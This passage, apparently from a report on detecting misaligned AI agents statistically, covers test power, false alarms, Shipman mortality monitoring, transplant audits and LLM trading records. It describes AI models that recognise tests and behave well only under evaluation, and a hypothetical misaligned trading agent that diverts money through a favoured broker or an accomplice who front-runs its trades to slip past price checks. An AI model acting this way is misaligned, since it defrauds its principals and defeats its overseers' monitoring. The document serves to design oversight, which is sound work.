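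The 14% is also an average over all rejected agents, whether they narrowly missed the threshold or fell far below it. With a base rate of 1%, an agent that averages exactly 5.34% over 619 contracts has a 2.7% chance of being misaligned. For the agent that averaged 5.2%, the chance is 6%. It would be 18% for an average of 5%, and 83% for an average of 4.5%. The overseer should therefore report the average saving as well as the verdict.

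A second test of the same length helps if bad luck is the only other explanation for the rejection. It would reject 6.4 of the 8 misaligned agents and about 2.5 of the 49.5 aligned ones, so an agent that failed both tests would have a 72% probability of being misaligned. The second test would take another 619 contracts.

### Testing many agents at once

A company that tests 1,000 aligned agents at the 5% level will wrongly reject about 50 of them. Looking only at the worst performer doesn't help, because after 619 contracts each, the unluckiest of 1,000 aligned agents will have an average saving of about 4.7%, lower than a misaligned agent's expected 5%.

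The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each agent then gets a rate of 0.005%, and the chance of even one false alarm among all 1,000 is at most 5%. The multiplier z_α rises from 1.645 to 3.891, so the number of contracts per agent becomes

N = (3.891 + 0.842)²/0.1² ≈ 2,240,

instead of 619. At ten a week, the last contract would settle in week 237, after more than four and a half years. If the overseer used the stricter threshold with only 619 contracts, the power would fall from 80% to 8%. With open-ended bets, the threshold rises from $20 to $20,000, and a misaligned agent takes about 1,980 contracts on average to reach it, instead of 599.

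Most companies don't need to be that strict. If 10 of the 1,000 agents are misaligned, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per agent would produce about one wrong rejection for every eight correct ones. A test with that rate takes 1,546 contracts. If the 1,000 agents are copies of a single policy, the overseer should pool their contracts instead of testing each copy separately.

### Probabilities and error rates

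The 14% figure comes from Bayesian reasoning, which combines the evidence with a prior probability, here the base rate. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, compare this approach with the one that controls error rates. Both can use the likelihood ratio for the whole record, which in our example equals the money in the overseer's bets. A Bayesian overseer who has to decide now rejects the agent when

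prior odds of misalignment × likelihood ratio ≥ cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed detection.

Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 1%, replacing an aligned agent costs $50,000, and keeping a misaligned one for another year costs $260,000. The likelihood ratio then has to reach 99 × 50,000/260,000, or about 19, to justify replacement. This is close to the betting test's $20 threshold only by coincidence. With a prior of 10%, a ratio of 1.7 would be enough. If replacement cost $200,000 and the prior was 1%, the ratio would have to reach 76.

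At a ratio of 19, the agent still has an 84% probability of being aligned. Replacing it is still reasonable, because a missed detection is about five times as harmful as a false alarm. Ville's inequality limits false alarms at any threshold the overseer chooses, but as Polson and colleagues point out, it doesn't determine which threshold is best.

The Bayesian approach gives the overseer the probability that the agent is misaligned and takes the costs into account. Its weakness here is that it needs a prior, and nobody knows what share of purchasing agents is misaligned. An overseer who already distrusts the agent could choose a prior that almost guarantees a rejection. The error-rate approach needs no prior, so a company and a developer who disagree about how common misalignment is can still agree in advance on a 5% false alarm rate. The two approaches can also differ in which aligned agents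 they protect when skill varies. A Bayesian test that averages over all aligned agents can limit false alarms to 5% overall while rejecting the clumsiest ones more often.

An overseer could use an error rate to decide when to open an investigation and a Bayesian calculation to decide what to do about the agent. The Bayesian calculation is worth repeating with several priors. If the overseer would replace the agent at a 10% prior probability of misalignment but not at 1%, it needs better evidence about the base rate or about this agent.

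### What a pass shows

A pass means that the test didn't detect a shortfall, so its value depends on which shortfalls the test could have detected. The next table shows this for different numbers of contracts. The last column assumes a 10% prior probability that the agent is misaligned.

| Settled contracts | Shortfall detectable with 80% power (points) | Power against a one-point shortfall | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
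|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 12% | 9.4% |
| 130 | 2.2 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 619 | 1.0 | 80% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 94% | 0.8% |

A pass after 20 contracts is almost no evidence of alignment, since most misaligned agents would pass too. An agent can also pass when its record points towards misalignment. With 130 contracts, the test rejects an agent only if its average is below 4.56%, so an agent that averages 5% passes, even though that record is nearly twice as likely to come from the misaligned agent as from an aligned one.

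The overseer should therefore report the range of shortfalls that remain plausible. For the agent that averaged 5% over 130 contracts, the upper 95% limit on the shortfall is 2.4 percentage points, or $1,200 per contract. For an agent that averaged 6% over 619 contracts, the limit would be 0.66 points. A manager who reads "the shortfall could be as large as 2.4 points" is less likely to be reassured than one who reads "no significant shortfall".

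### When the agent behaves differently under test

A good record predicts future behaviour only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine an AI coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. They assume that a misaligned assistant inserts a security flaw into 1% of its tasks, whether or not it is being tested. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests without a flaw, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000.

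Now suppose that a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and cares only about what happens in real work. It will pass as reliably as an aligned one, so after 1,000 passes the probability is still 50%. Kovařík and colleagues also find that, in some settings, additional tests add nothing even when a misaligned AI can only sometimes tell tests from real work. Their models are deliberately simple, and they warn against applying the results directly to real systems. But they cite an evaluation in which Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, wrote in its reasoning that the task seemed to be a test of ethical behaviour.

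More tests help if the AI can't tell them from real work. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) prove this in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* for a model in which the AI has no memory of earlier tasks. A misaligned AI then risks exposure whenever it acts on its own goals, because any task might be a test. With enough tests, the developer can screen out misaligned AIs as reliably as it likes. In some cases, the risk of exposure also makes a misaligned AI behave well most of the time, both in tests and in real work.

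The purchasing test has an advantage over laboratory tests because the overseer scores real contracts. A misaligned agent that passes by saving 6% on all of them has to give the company what it wants for the whole period. The assumption is more doubtful when the overseer relies on simulated negotiations, or tests the agent on small contracts before trusting it with large ones. It is also doubtful after the test ends, so the overseer should keep scoring contracts after a pass, for example with the CUSUM chart described earlier.

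## A worked case: finding a murderous doctor in death rates

The purchasing agent is invented, so nobody can check whether the overseer's verdict on it is right. A real case of the same kind is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than twenty years. About 27,000 other general practitioners (GPs) worked in England and Wales, and hardly any of them can have been trying to kill their patients. Most of his victims were elderly, and elderly people often die at home, so no single death was proof of murder. After his arrest in 1998, a public inquiry examined the deaths individually and identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. Statisticians could then work out when the death rate among his patients might have exposed him.

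### An alarm in 1985, in theory

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an early analysis by Richard Baker. He counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or at his practice, and compared the total with the number expected from other local GPs. By 1998 Shipman had signed 224 more than expected for patients aged 65 or over. The inquiry later confirmed almost exactly that many victims in this age group.

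To find out when the excess became suspicious, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's sequential test to Shipman's record. If O is the number of deaths so far and E is the number expected, the running total for a test against a doubled death rate is

0.693·O − E,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The total falls by 0.31 per expected death for an ordinary doctor, and rises by 0.39 for a doctor whose patients die twice as often as expected. With both error rates at 1%, the alarm threshold is 4.6, which the second doctor reaches after about 12 excess deaths. With error rates of one in a million, the threshold is 13.8 and it takes about 36.

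Shipman's death total could have set off an alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. Spiegelhalter (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, says the alarm would have come after only about 40 deaths, with a very low error rate. By the inquiry's count, 64 confirmed or probable victims had died by then. Spiegelhalter's number may be lower because the death certificates analysed left out younger victims.

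E adjusts for patients' risk, so it should ideally be higher for a doctor with frail patients. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the score for each patient in a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. The total rises by 0.68 if a patient with a 1% risk dies, and by 0.43 if a patient with a 30% risk dies. If the patient survives, the total falls by 0.01 at 1% risk and by 0.26 at 30% risk.

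The 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody was collecting GPs' death rates. The date also depends on the data and the comparison group. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that with another choice of these, the alarm would have come in 1997. The calculation also doesn't show how many innocent doctors would have set off the same alarm.

### Twelve alarms among 1,009 doctors

The inquiry commissioned Paul Aylin, Nicky Best and colleagues at Imperial College London to find out. They linked routine records to calculate yearly death rates for 1,009 GPs in five health authorities from 1993, the first year with usable data. Even after they adjusted for age, the rates varied more than 30-fold. The records contained little else about the patients, so the team widened the range it treated as normal to allow for unmeasured differences between GPs' patients.

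Spiegelhalter and Best published a chart in which 12 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. The team's paper, *Following Shipman* (2003), reports 33 alarms (3.3%) among the same 1,009 doctors. The counts differ because the chart was set to detect an increase of two standard deviations for the 33 alarms and four for the 12, according to *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005).

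If the rest of England and Wales resembled the pilot areas, the stricter setting would have flagged about 300 innocent doctors, and the looser one nearly 860. Shipman didn't stand out among those flagged. A second *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2025) calls his death rate extreme but notes that some other GPs had higher ones.

Billett and colleagues investigated five of the 11 innocent doctors. In the year their chart signalled, each doctor had 16 to 29 more patient deaths than expected for the patients' age and sex. That is more than the roughly ten people a year Shipman killed in mid-career. More than a third of the deaths among the five doctors' patients occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally.

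Two experienced GPs then read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. In 39 cases, neither would have signed the death certificate, because the notes contained too little information. The GPs knew the purpose of the review and whose patients had died, which may have influenced them. Billett and colleagues also warn that a "nursing-home effect" doesn't rule out bad care in the nursing homes. The investigation was slow and expensive, even though it covered only one year for each doctor.

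The pilot's alarm would also have come much later than 1985. In evidence to the later Thirlwall Inquiry into baby deaths at a Chester hospital, Dr Edile Murdoch estimated that the 1993–99 chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

### Looking for a killer in a group practice

In the Imperial team's simulations, seven years of monitoring detected 82% to 97% of GPs who murdered ten patients a year, depending on the threshold. But in 2004, patients began to register with practices instead of individual doctors. When the team monitored whole practices, detection fell to between 41% and 75%, because the record also included ordinary deaths among the other doctors' patients.

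Seven years is also longer than most groups of doctors stay together. In Scotland, 96% of the practices open at the end of 2005 had existed for at least three years, but only 60% had kept the same partners for that long, and only 40% had kept all their doctors. A murderer who knew about the monitoring could change practices before the evidence accumulated. Shipman seems to have changed practices after he was nearly caught. Researchers in Scotland therefore tested what monitoring could achieve in three years.

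The researchers simulated 75 practices with 5,400 patients each. The practices' death rates varied as much as real Scottish rates did after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. They then added five or ten murders a year to one practice and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each year.

A practice of this size has about 59 deaths a year, or 178 in three years, with a standard deviation of about 13 from chance alone. Five murders a year would add 15 deaths over the three years, which is barely more than one standard deviation. If only deaths outside hospitals and other institutions are counted, the expected three-year total falls to about 49, with a standard deviation of 7. The same 15 murders are then about two standard deviations, provided that the doctor kills patients in their homes, as Shipman did.

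The researchers compared the CUSUM with two other charts. The Shewhart chart compares practices with each other over the whole period, and the moving-average chart combines two consecutive years. In the next table, the first number in each range is the detection rate for a killer in a practice with a fairly low (lower-quartile) underlying death rate, and the second is for a practice with a fairly high (upper-quartile) one. The last column shows how many of 998 real practices set off an alarm when the charts used home deaths.

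| Chart | Ten murders a year, home deaths | Five a year, home deaths | Ten a year, all deaths | Real practices flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, sensitive setting | 95–100% | 44–96% | 53–95% | 28% |
| CUSUM, strict setting | 85–99% | 25–88% | 42–92% | 15% |
| Shewhart, 95% limits | 82–100% | 8–93% | 9–92% | 3% |
| Moving average, sensitive setting | 69–74% | 35–61% | 15–36% | 28% |

The CUSUM was the most sensitive chart overall, but it reliably caught more than half of the killers only at ten murders a year. It also flagged between 15% and 28% of real practices, nearly all of them presumably innocent. For a killer exactly like Shipman, the Shewhart chart seems better, since it caught at least 82% of such killers and flagged only 3% of practices. But at five murders a year, it would miss more than nine in ten killers in practices with low death rates.

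False alarms lead to expensive investigations, which have to be confidential and forensic. False alarms can also harm the doctors under suspicion, and after years of them people may ignore a true one. In a separate pilot in Northern Ireland, 15.8% of practices had unusually high death rates, and differences between patients seemed to explain every case.

The Scottish researchers concluded that monitoring could at best be a backstop. They argued that a system that detects a killer only after 30 or more murders isn't meaningfully effective, and that the priority should be to account properly for every death. They favoured having a second doctor certify each death, provided that doctor takes the possibility of foul play seriously.

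England and Wales eventually adopted a version of this idea. Since 9 September 2024, medical examiners have independently scrutinised every death there that isn't referred to a coroner, according to NHS England's *National Medical Examiner report 2024*. The UK government's *An overview of the death certification reforms* lists the Shipman Inquiry among the inquiries and reports that stressed the need for the change.

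Death rates have been more useful for finding problems that affect a whole hospital. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, by researchers who run such a system, says the system's CUSUM alerts played a critical part in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which revealed severe failings in emergency care. A failing department can affect far more patients than one doctor does, and investigators can improve it without proving intent.

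### Seven tests of one transplant programme

The Shipman analyses at least used the same kind of test. In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants over concern about rising deaths. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 transplants since 1986. Of the patients, 79 (21%) had died within 30 days, compared with a benchmark of 15%. Only five of the last ten had died within 30 days.

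The table gives each test's result after the last operation and its probability of a false alarm at any point in the series if the true rate had stayed constant.

| Test | Result at the end | First alarm at operation | False alarm rate over the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average differs from 15% | High | 16 | 17% |
| Average exceeds 20% | No alarm | 19 | 28% |
| Eight deaths in any ten operations | No alarm | 230 | 0.2% |
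| Five deaths in a row | No alarm | 230 | 2.3% |
| Sequential probability ratio test, 20% against 15% | High | 56 | 5% |
| CUSUM | High | 57 | 11% |
| Cumulative risk-adjusted mortality chart | No alarm | 104 (for a fall in deaths) | 25% |

The death rate was too high at the end on three tests and not on the other four. Four of the seven gave their first alarm by 1990, about ten years before the suspension. Defenders and critics of the programme could each have chosen a test that supported their view. Each test has a known false alarm rate if the hospital adopts it before the first operation. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that no one can calculate that rate if people decide to test, and choose the test, after seeing poor results.

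The 15% benchmark was also uncertain, because no definitive national average could be established. The other British centres averaged 10.7% in the late 1990s, and a lower benchmark would have made St George's look worse. Among the most recent patients, whose risk factors were on record, there were about twice as many deaths as predicted. That is a reason to review the cases, but it doesn't correct for choosing the test after the fact.

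### How far the comparison extends to AI agents

An agent that deals with unusually stubborn suppliers is in much the same position as a doctor with many nursing-home patients. Replacing agents every few months shortens their records, just as turnover shortens doctors' records. If most agents are aligned, most alarms will be false, as they were for GPs.

The comparison with Shipman is weaker for an AI that runs as many copies. He was one person, whereas a misaligned policy may run in thousands of places at once, and the overseer can pool the results. If all 75 simulated practices had employed a copy of the same killer, at five murders a year each, there would have been 375 extra deaths in the first year. That is more than five times the chance variation in the total, as long as nothing else, such as a bad flu season, raised deaths everywhere. But a chart comparing the practices with each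 other would not have revealed the murders, because the average would have risen too, so an overseer of many copies needs a reference from outside the group.

An AI agent can also produce outcomes much faster. The average Scottish practice has about 16 deaths outside institutions a year, while the purchasing agent signs 520 contracts and an agent with shorter tasks could finish thousands. But the settlement delay was shorter for the doctors, because a death is known almost at once, even if the statistics take months to compile.

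After an alarm, the overseer of an agent usually has more evidence to examine than the investigators of a doctor. The GPs who reviewed the patients' notes could not reach a view on a quarter of the deaths because the notes had too little detail. An agent can leave a record of every message and action, though the overseer has to make sure that the agent can't alter it. Investigators also can't repeat a home visit with a different doctor to see whether the patient would survive, but an overseer can repeat a negotiation with only the supplier's name changed to see whether the agent favours that supplier.

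## A worked case: AI agents that trade

Language-model agents have traded real money in public, and anyone can read their profits and losses. Because the outcomes are noisy and sometimes heavy-tailed, these records show how much an observer can learn from results alone. The observer is testing whether an agent is skilled or lucky, not whether it is aligned. The observer starts from the null hypothesis that the agent does no better than a benchmark, and rejects it if returns are unusually high. The overseer of the purchasing agent looks for unusually low savings instead, but the statistics are the same.

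### How many years a record needs

An agent's information ratio is its average annual return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. An agent that beats a stock index by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an information ratio of 0.5. The Sharpe ratio is the same measure with cash as the benchmark.

The information ratio (IR) is the effect size δ with a year as the episode. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the sample-size formula from earlier therefore gives the number of years as

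T = 6.18/IR².

| Information ratio | Years for 80% power | Power after one year | Power after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 13% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 6 | 26% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 64% | 11% |

Recording returns every day instead of every year doesn't shorten the wait. A year has about 252 trading days, but the daily ratio is smaller than the annual one by a factor of √252, so the test needs 252 times as many observations.

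The formula implies that a Sharpe ratio calculated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1, so its 95% interval is about 3.9 wide. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found a median width of 3.9 across 26 runs of trading agents, each covering about a year. An agent with an observed ratio of 1.5 could plausibly have a true ratio anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5.

### The minimum track record length

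Investors more often start from a record they already have and ask whether it is long enough. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, derive the length a record needs before its Sharpe ratio is significantly above a threshold. The number of observations is

n = 1 + (1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4) × (z_α/(S − S*))²,

where S is the observed Sharpe ratio per period and S* is the threshold. The skewness γ₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ rises with the frequency of extremes. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

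For normally distributed monthly returns with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the formula gives 35 months for a threshold of zero. If the skewness is −2 and the kurtosis is 10, as might happen with a strategy that usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, it gives 59 months. The second record must be longer because, if it happens to contain no crash, its average is too high and its standard deviation too low, which both raise the ratio. López de Prado (2017) therefore warns in *The Sharp Razor* that the plain Sharpe ratio exaggerates the skill behind such investments.

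These lengths are shorter than the six years in the table because they are only long enough to make the observed ratio barely significant. An agent with a true ratio of 1 would have about a 50% chance of a significant result after 35 months. The correction also relies on skewness and kurtosis estimated from the same record, and the returns in that record may look normal until the first crash. If the tails are so heavy that the kurtosis is infinite, the formula fails and the observer needs the robust methods described earlier.

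Showing that a strategy's Sharpe ratio is higher than another strategy's takes a much longer track record than showing that it is above zero. In an example from *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets*, the 2019 paper's preferred strategy had twice the Sharpe ratio of one simpler strategy and four times that of another. Showing that it was really better would take 117 years of monthly returns for the first comparison and 52 years for the second.

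### What a two-week contest could detect

Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, is probably the best-known public test of trading agents. In its first season, in late 2025, six models each got $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives and could borrow to enlarge their bets. In one log that Nof1 published, a Claude model with an account worth about $12,300 held positions worth 7.4 times as much, so a 1% fall in prices would have cost it 7.4% of the account.

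About ten days in, the models DeepSeek and Qwen had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated a trader that made random bets on the same coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the best model. With six such traders acting independently, the chance that at least one would do that well was 47%. After prices turned, DeepSeek and Qwen finished with small gains and the other four models with losses. Ross judged that none had done better than random trading.

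Nof1 had been cautious from the start, writing in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it didn't expect any model to do well and that "early successes may be the result of luck". It also acknowledged the small samples and short evaluation period.

In the next season, eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests, with $10,000 per model in each contest. According to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor, only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital.

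Two weeks is 1/26 of a year, so an agent would need an information ratio of 2.487 × √26, or about 12.7, for a single contest to have an 80% chance of detecting its skill. If an account's returns have a standard deviation of 60% a year, which is 11.8% over two weeks, the agent would have to beat the benchmark by an average of 29 percentage points every two weeks. An agent with an information ratio of 1, which would take six years to establish, would pass the test 7% of the time, compared with 5% for an agent with no skill.

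ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes Nof1's founder as saying that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12%. If six profits fell at random among 32 results, some model would profit in all four of its contests only about once in 300 times. But the contests appear to have covered the same two weeks, so one preference that happened to suit the market could have produced all four profits. The founder observed such preferences. For example, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones.

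The losses may be easier to explain than the gains, because trading costs accumulate steadily. In the contest where Grok did best, it made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade cost 0.03% of the account, costs alone would have taken 5% of Grok's money and 35% of Qwen's.

### Newer and longer records

Live tests in 2026 have been longer, but not long enough to separate skill from luck. From April, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* had ten models trade currencies, metals and a stock index at live prices for six weeks, starting with $100,000 each. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% to a loss of 15.1%. If ten independent traders had no skill and their returns had a standard deviation of about 24% a year, the gap between best and worst over six weeks would average the same 25 percentage points. Trading with borrowed money can easily make returns that volatile. The school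 describes the results as a snapshot, not a measure of long-term ability.

Adding more agents provides less evidence when their results are correlated. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts in which copies of one model traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, all in the same market of 12 tokens. If the correlation between accounts was 0.1, together they provided about as much evidence as ten independent accounts over the same period, or one account trading for seven months.

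Backtests, which replay past markets, can cover more time, but most have not. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and could measure the test length in ten that used real prices. In eight of those ten, the longest continuous test was shorter than a year. They also cite a one-year rerun of a published system, TradingAgents, on five stocks. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Telling the first ratio from zero with 80% power would take 33 years, and telling the second from zero would take 128.

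That rerun comes from *The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues, according to *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* in the newsletter harbourfrontquant, that public evidence can't yet separate real predictive ability from short-sample noise, missing costs and knowledge of the test period that a model acquired in training. It also objects that researchers try many versions of an agent and report the good ones. Xu and colleagues give the example of FinMem, whose developers chose whichever attitude to risk earned the highest return during the test itself. Xu and colleagues found no study that had corrected for such choices.

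Correcting for the number of strategies tried can greatly raise the Sharpe ratio that the chosen strategy has to beat. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of many unskilled strategies would be expected to reach by luck. With 545 attempts and 139 days of data, this raises the threshold from zero to 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year.

Longer backtests have mostly removed the reported advantage. In one covering two decades and more than 100 securities, the gains claimed for earlier language-model strategies shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. But Wang points out that the models' training data included text about many of those years. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data, it gave the right direction 75% of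 the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

Wang ran six models 91 times through the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026, partly with company names and dates hidden. The study measured alpha, the return left after subtracting what an agent earned by holding the market or favouring certain styles of stock. No run had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. This doesn't show that every agent lacked skill, because a single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 points. With that much noise, detecting a true alpha of 2 points a year would take 80 years.

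Repeating a run would not supply those years, because every repeat trades in the same market. Even in the same market, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

Wang also measured how each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales did over the next five trading days. On average, they did 0.10% worse than the market (95% interval −0.30% to 0.09%) and about as well as random choices of stocks from the same sectors on the same days. Any advantage over five days was therefore small, which a year's total return could not have shown.

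### An agent that diverts returns

Suppose a trading agent manages $10 million and should earn 10% a year, the same as its benchmark. A misaligned version diverts a tenth of that return, or $100,000 a year, by trading through a favoured broker at slightly bad prices, which lowers its return by one percentage point. If returns vary around the benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points a year, δ is 0.1 and the overseer needs 618 years of returns. With the 7.2 points of noise in Wang's runs, the overseer would need about 320 years.

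The overseer could instead compare the price of each trade with the best price available at that moment. Say the agent makes 2,000 trades a year, or eight per trading day, worth $50,000 each. It must divert $50 per trade, or 0.1% of the value. Suppose the gap between an aligned agent's price and the best available price has a known average and a standard deviation of 0.2%. Then δ is 0.5, and the test needs 25 trades, which takes four days.

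Both tests are meant to detect the same $100,000. The yearly return also reflects market movements while the agent held its positions, which add $1 million of noise. Price differences on 2,000 independent trades add only about $4,500 of noise. Comparing prices also involves no settlement delay, because the overseer knows the best available price as soon as the trade happens.

| What the overseer compares | Shortfall | Standard deviation | Time for 80% power |
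|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return with the benchmark | 1 point | 10 points | 618 years |
| Trade price with the best available price | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4 trading days |
| The same, with poor price records | 0.1% | 1% | 78 trading days |
| Trade price with the previous day's price | 0.1% | 2% | 310 trading days |

Some benchmarks already examine trades as well as returns. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents reported their trades faithfully, had evidence for them and kept them consistent with their accounts. Of 1,070 trading points, 73% had at least one gap, usually in the evidence, and the rate ranged from 52% to 91% across models. With about 80 trading points per model, a difference that large is very unlikely to be luck. But an agent can lack evidence for a trade without stealing, so these rates don't measure misalignment. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) also found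 differences in how agents behaved that returns alone couldn't reveal, including a tendency to make investments that didn't follow from their own analysis.

Comparing prices works only if the overseer gets them from an independent source and the agent diverts money through prices. Suppose the agent tells an accomplice each evening what it will buy the next day. The accomplice buys first and pushes the price up by 0.1%, so the agent pays the best price available and passes the test. The overseer could compare each trade with the previous day's price, but prices move so much in a day that this test would take about 15 months, or longer if stocks rise and fall together. If the agent buys worthless shares from the accomplice at the market price, no price comparison will reveal it. The loss appears only when the shares fall, and the overseer has to find it in the returns or ask why the agent bought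 them.
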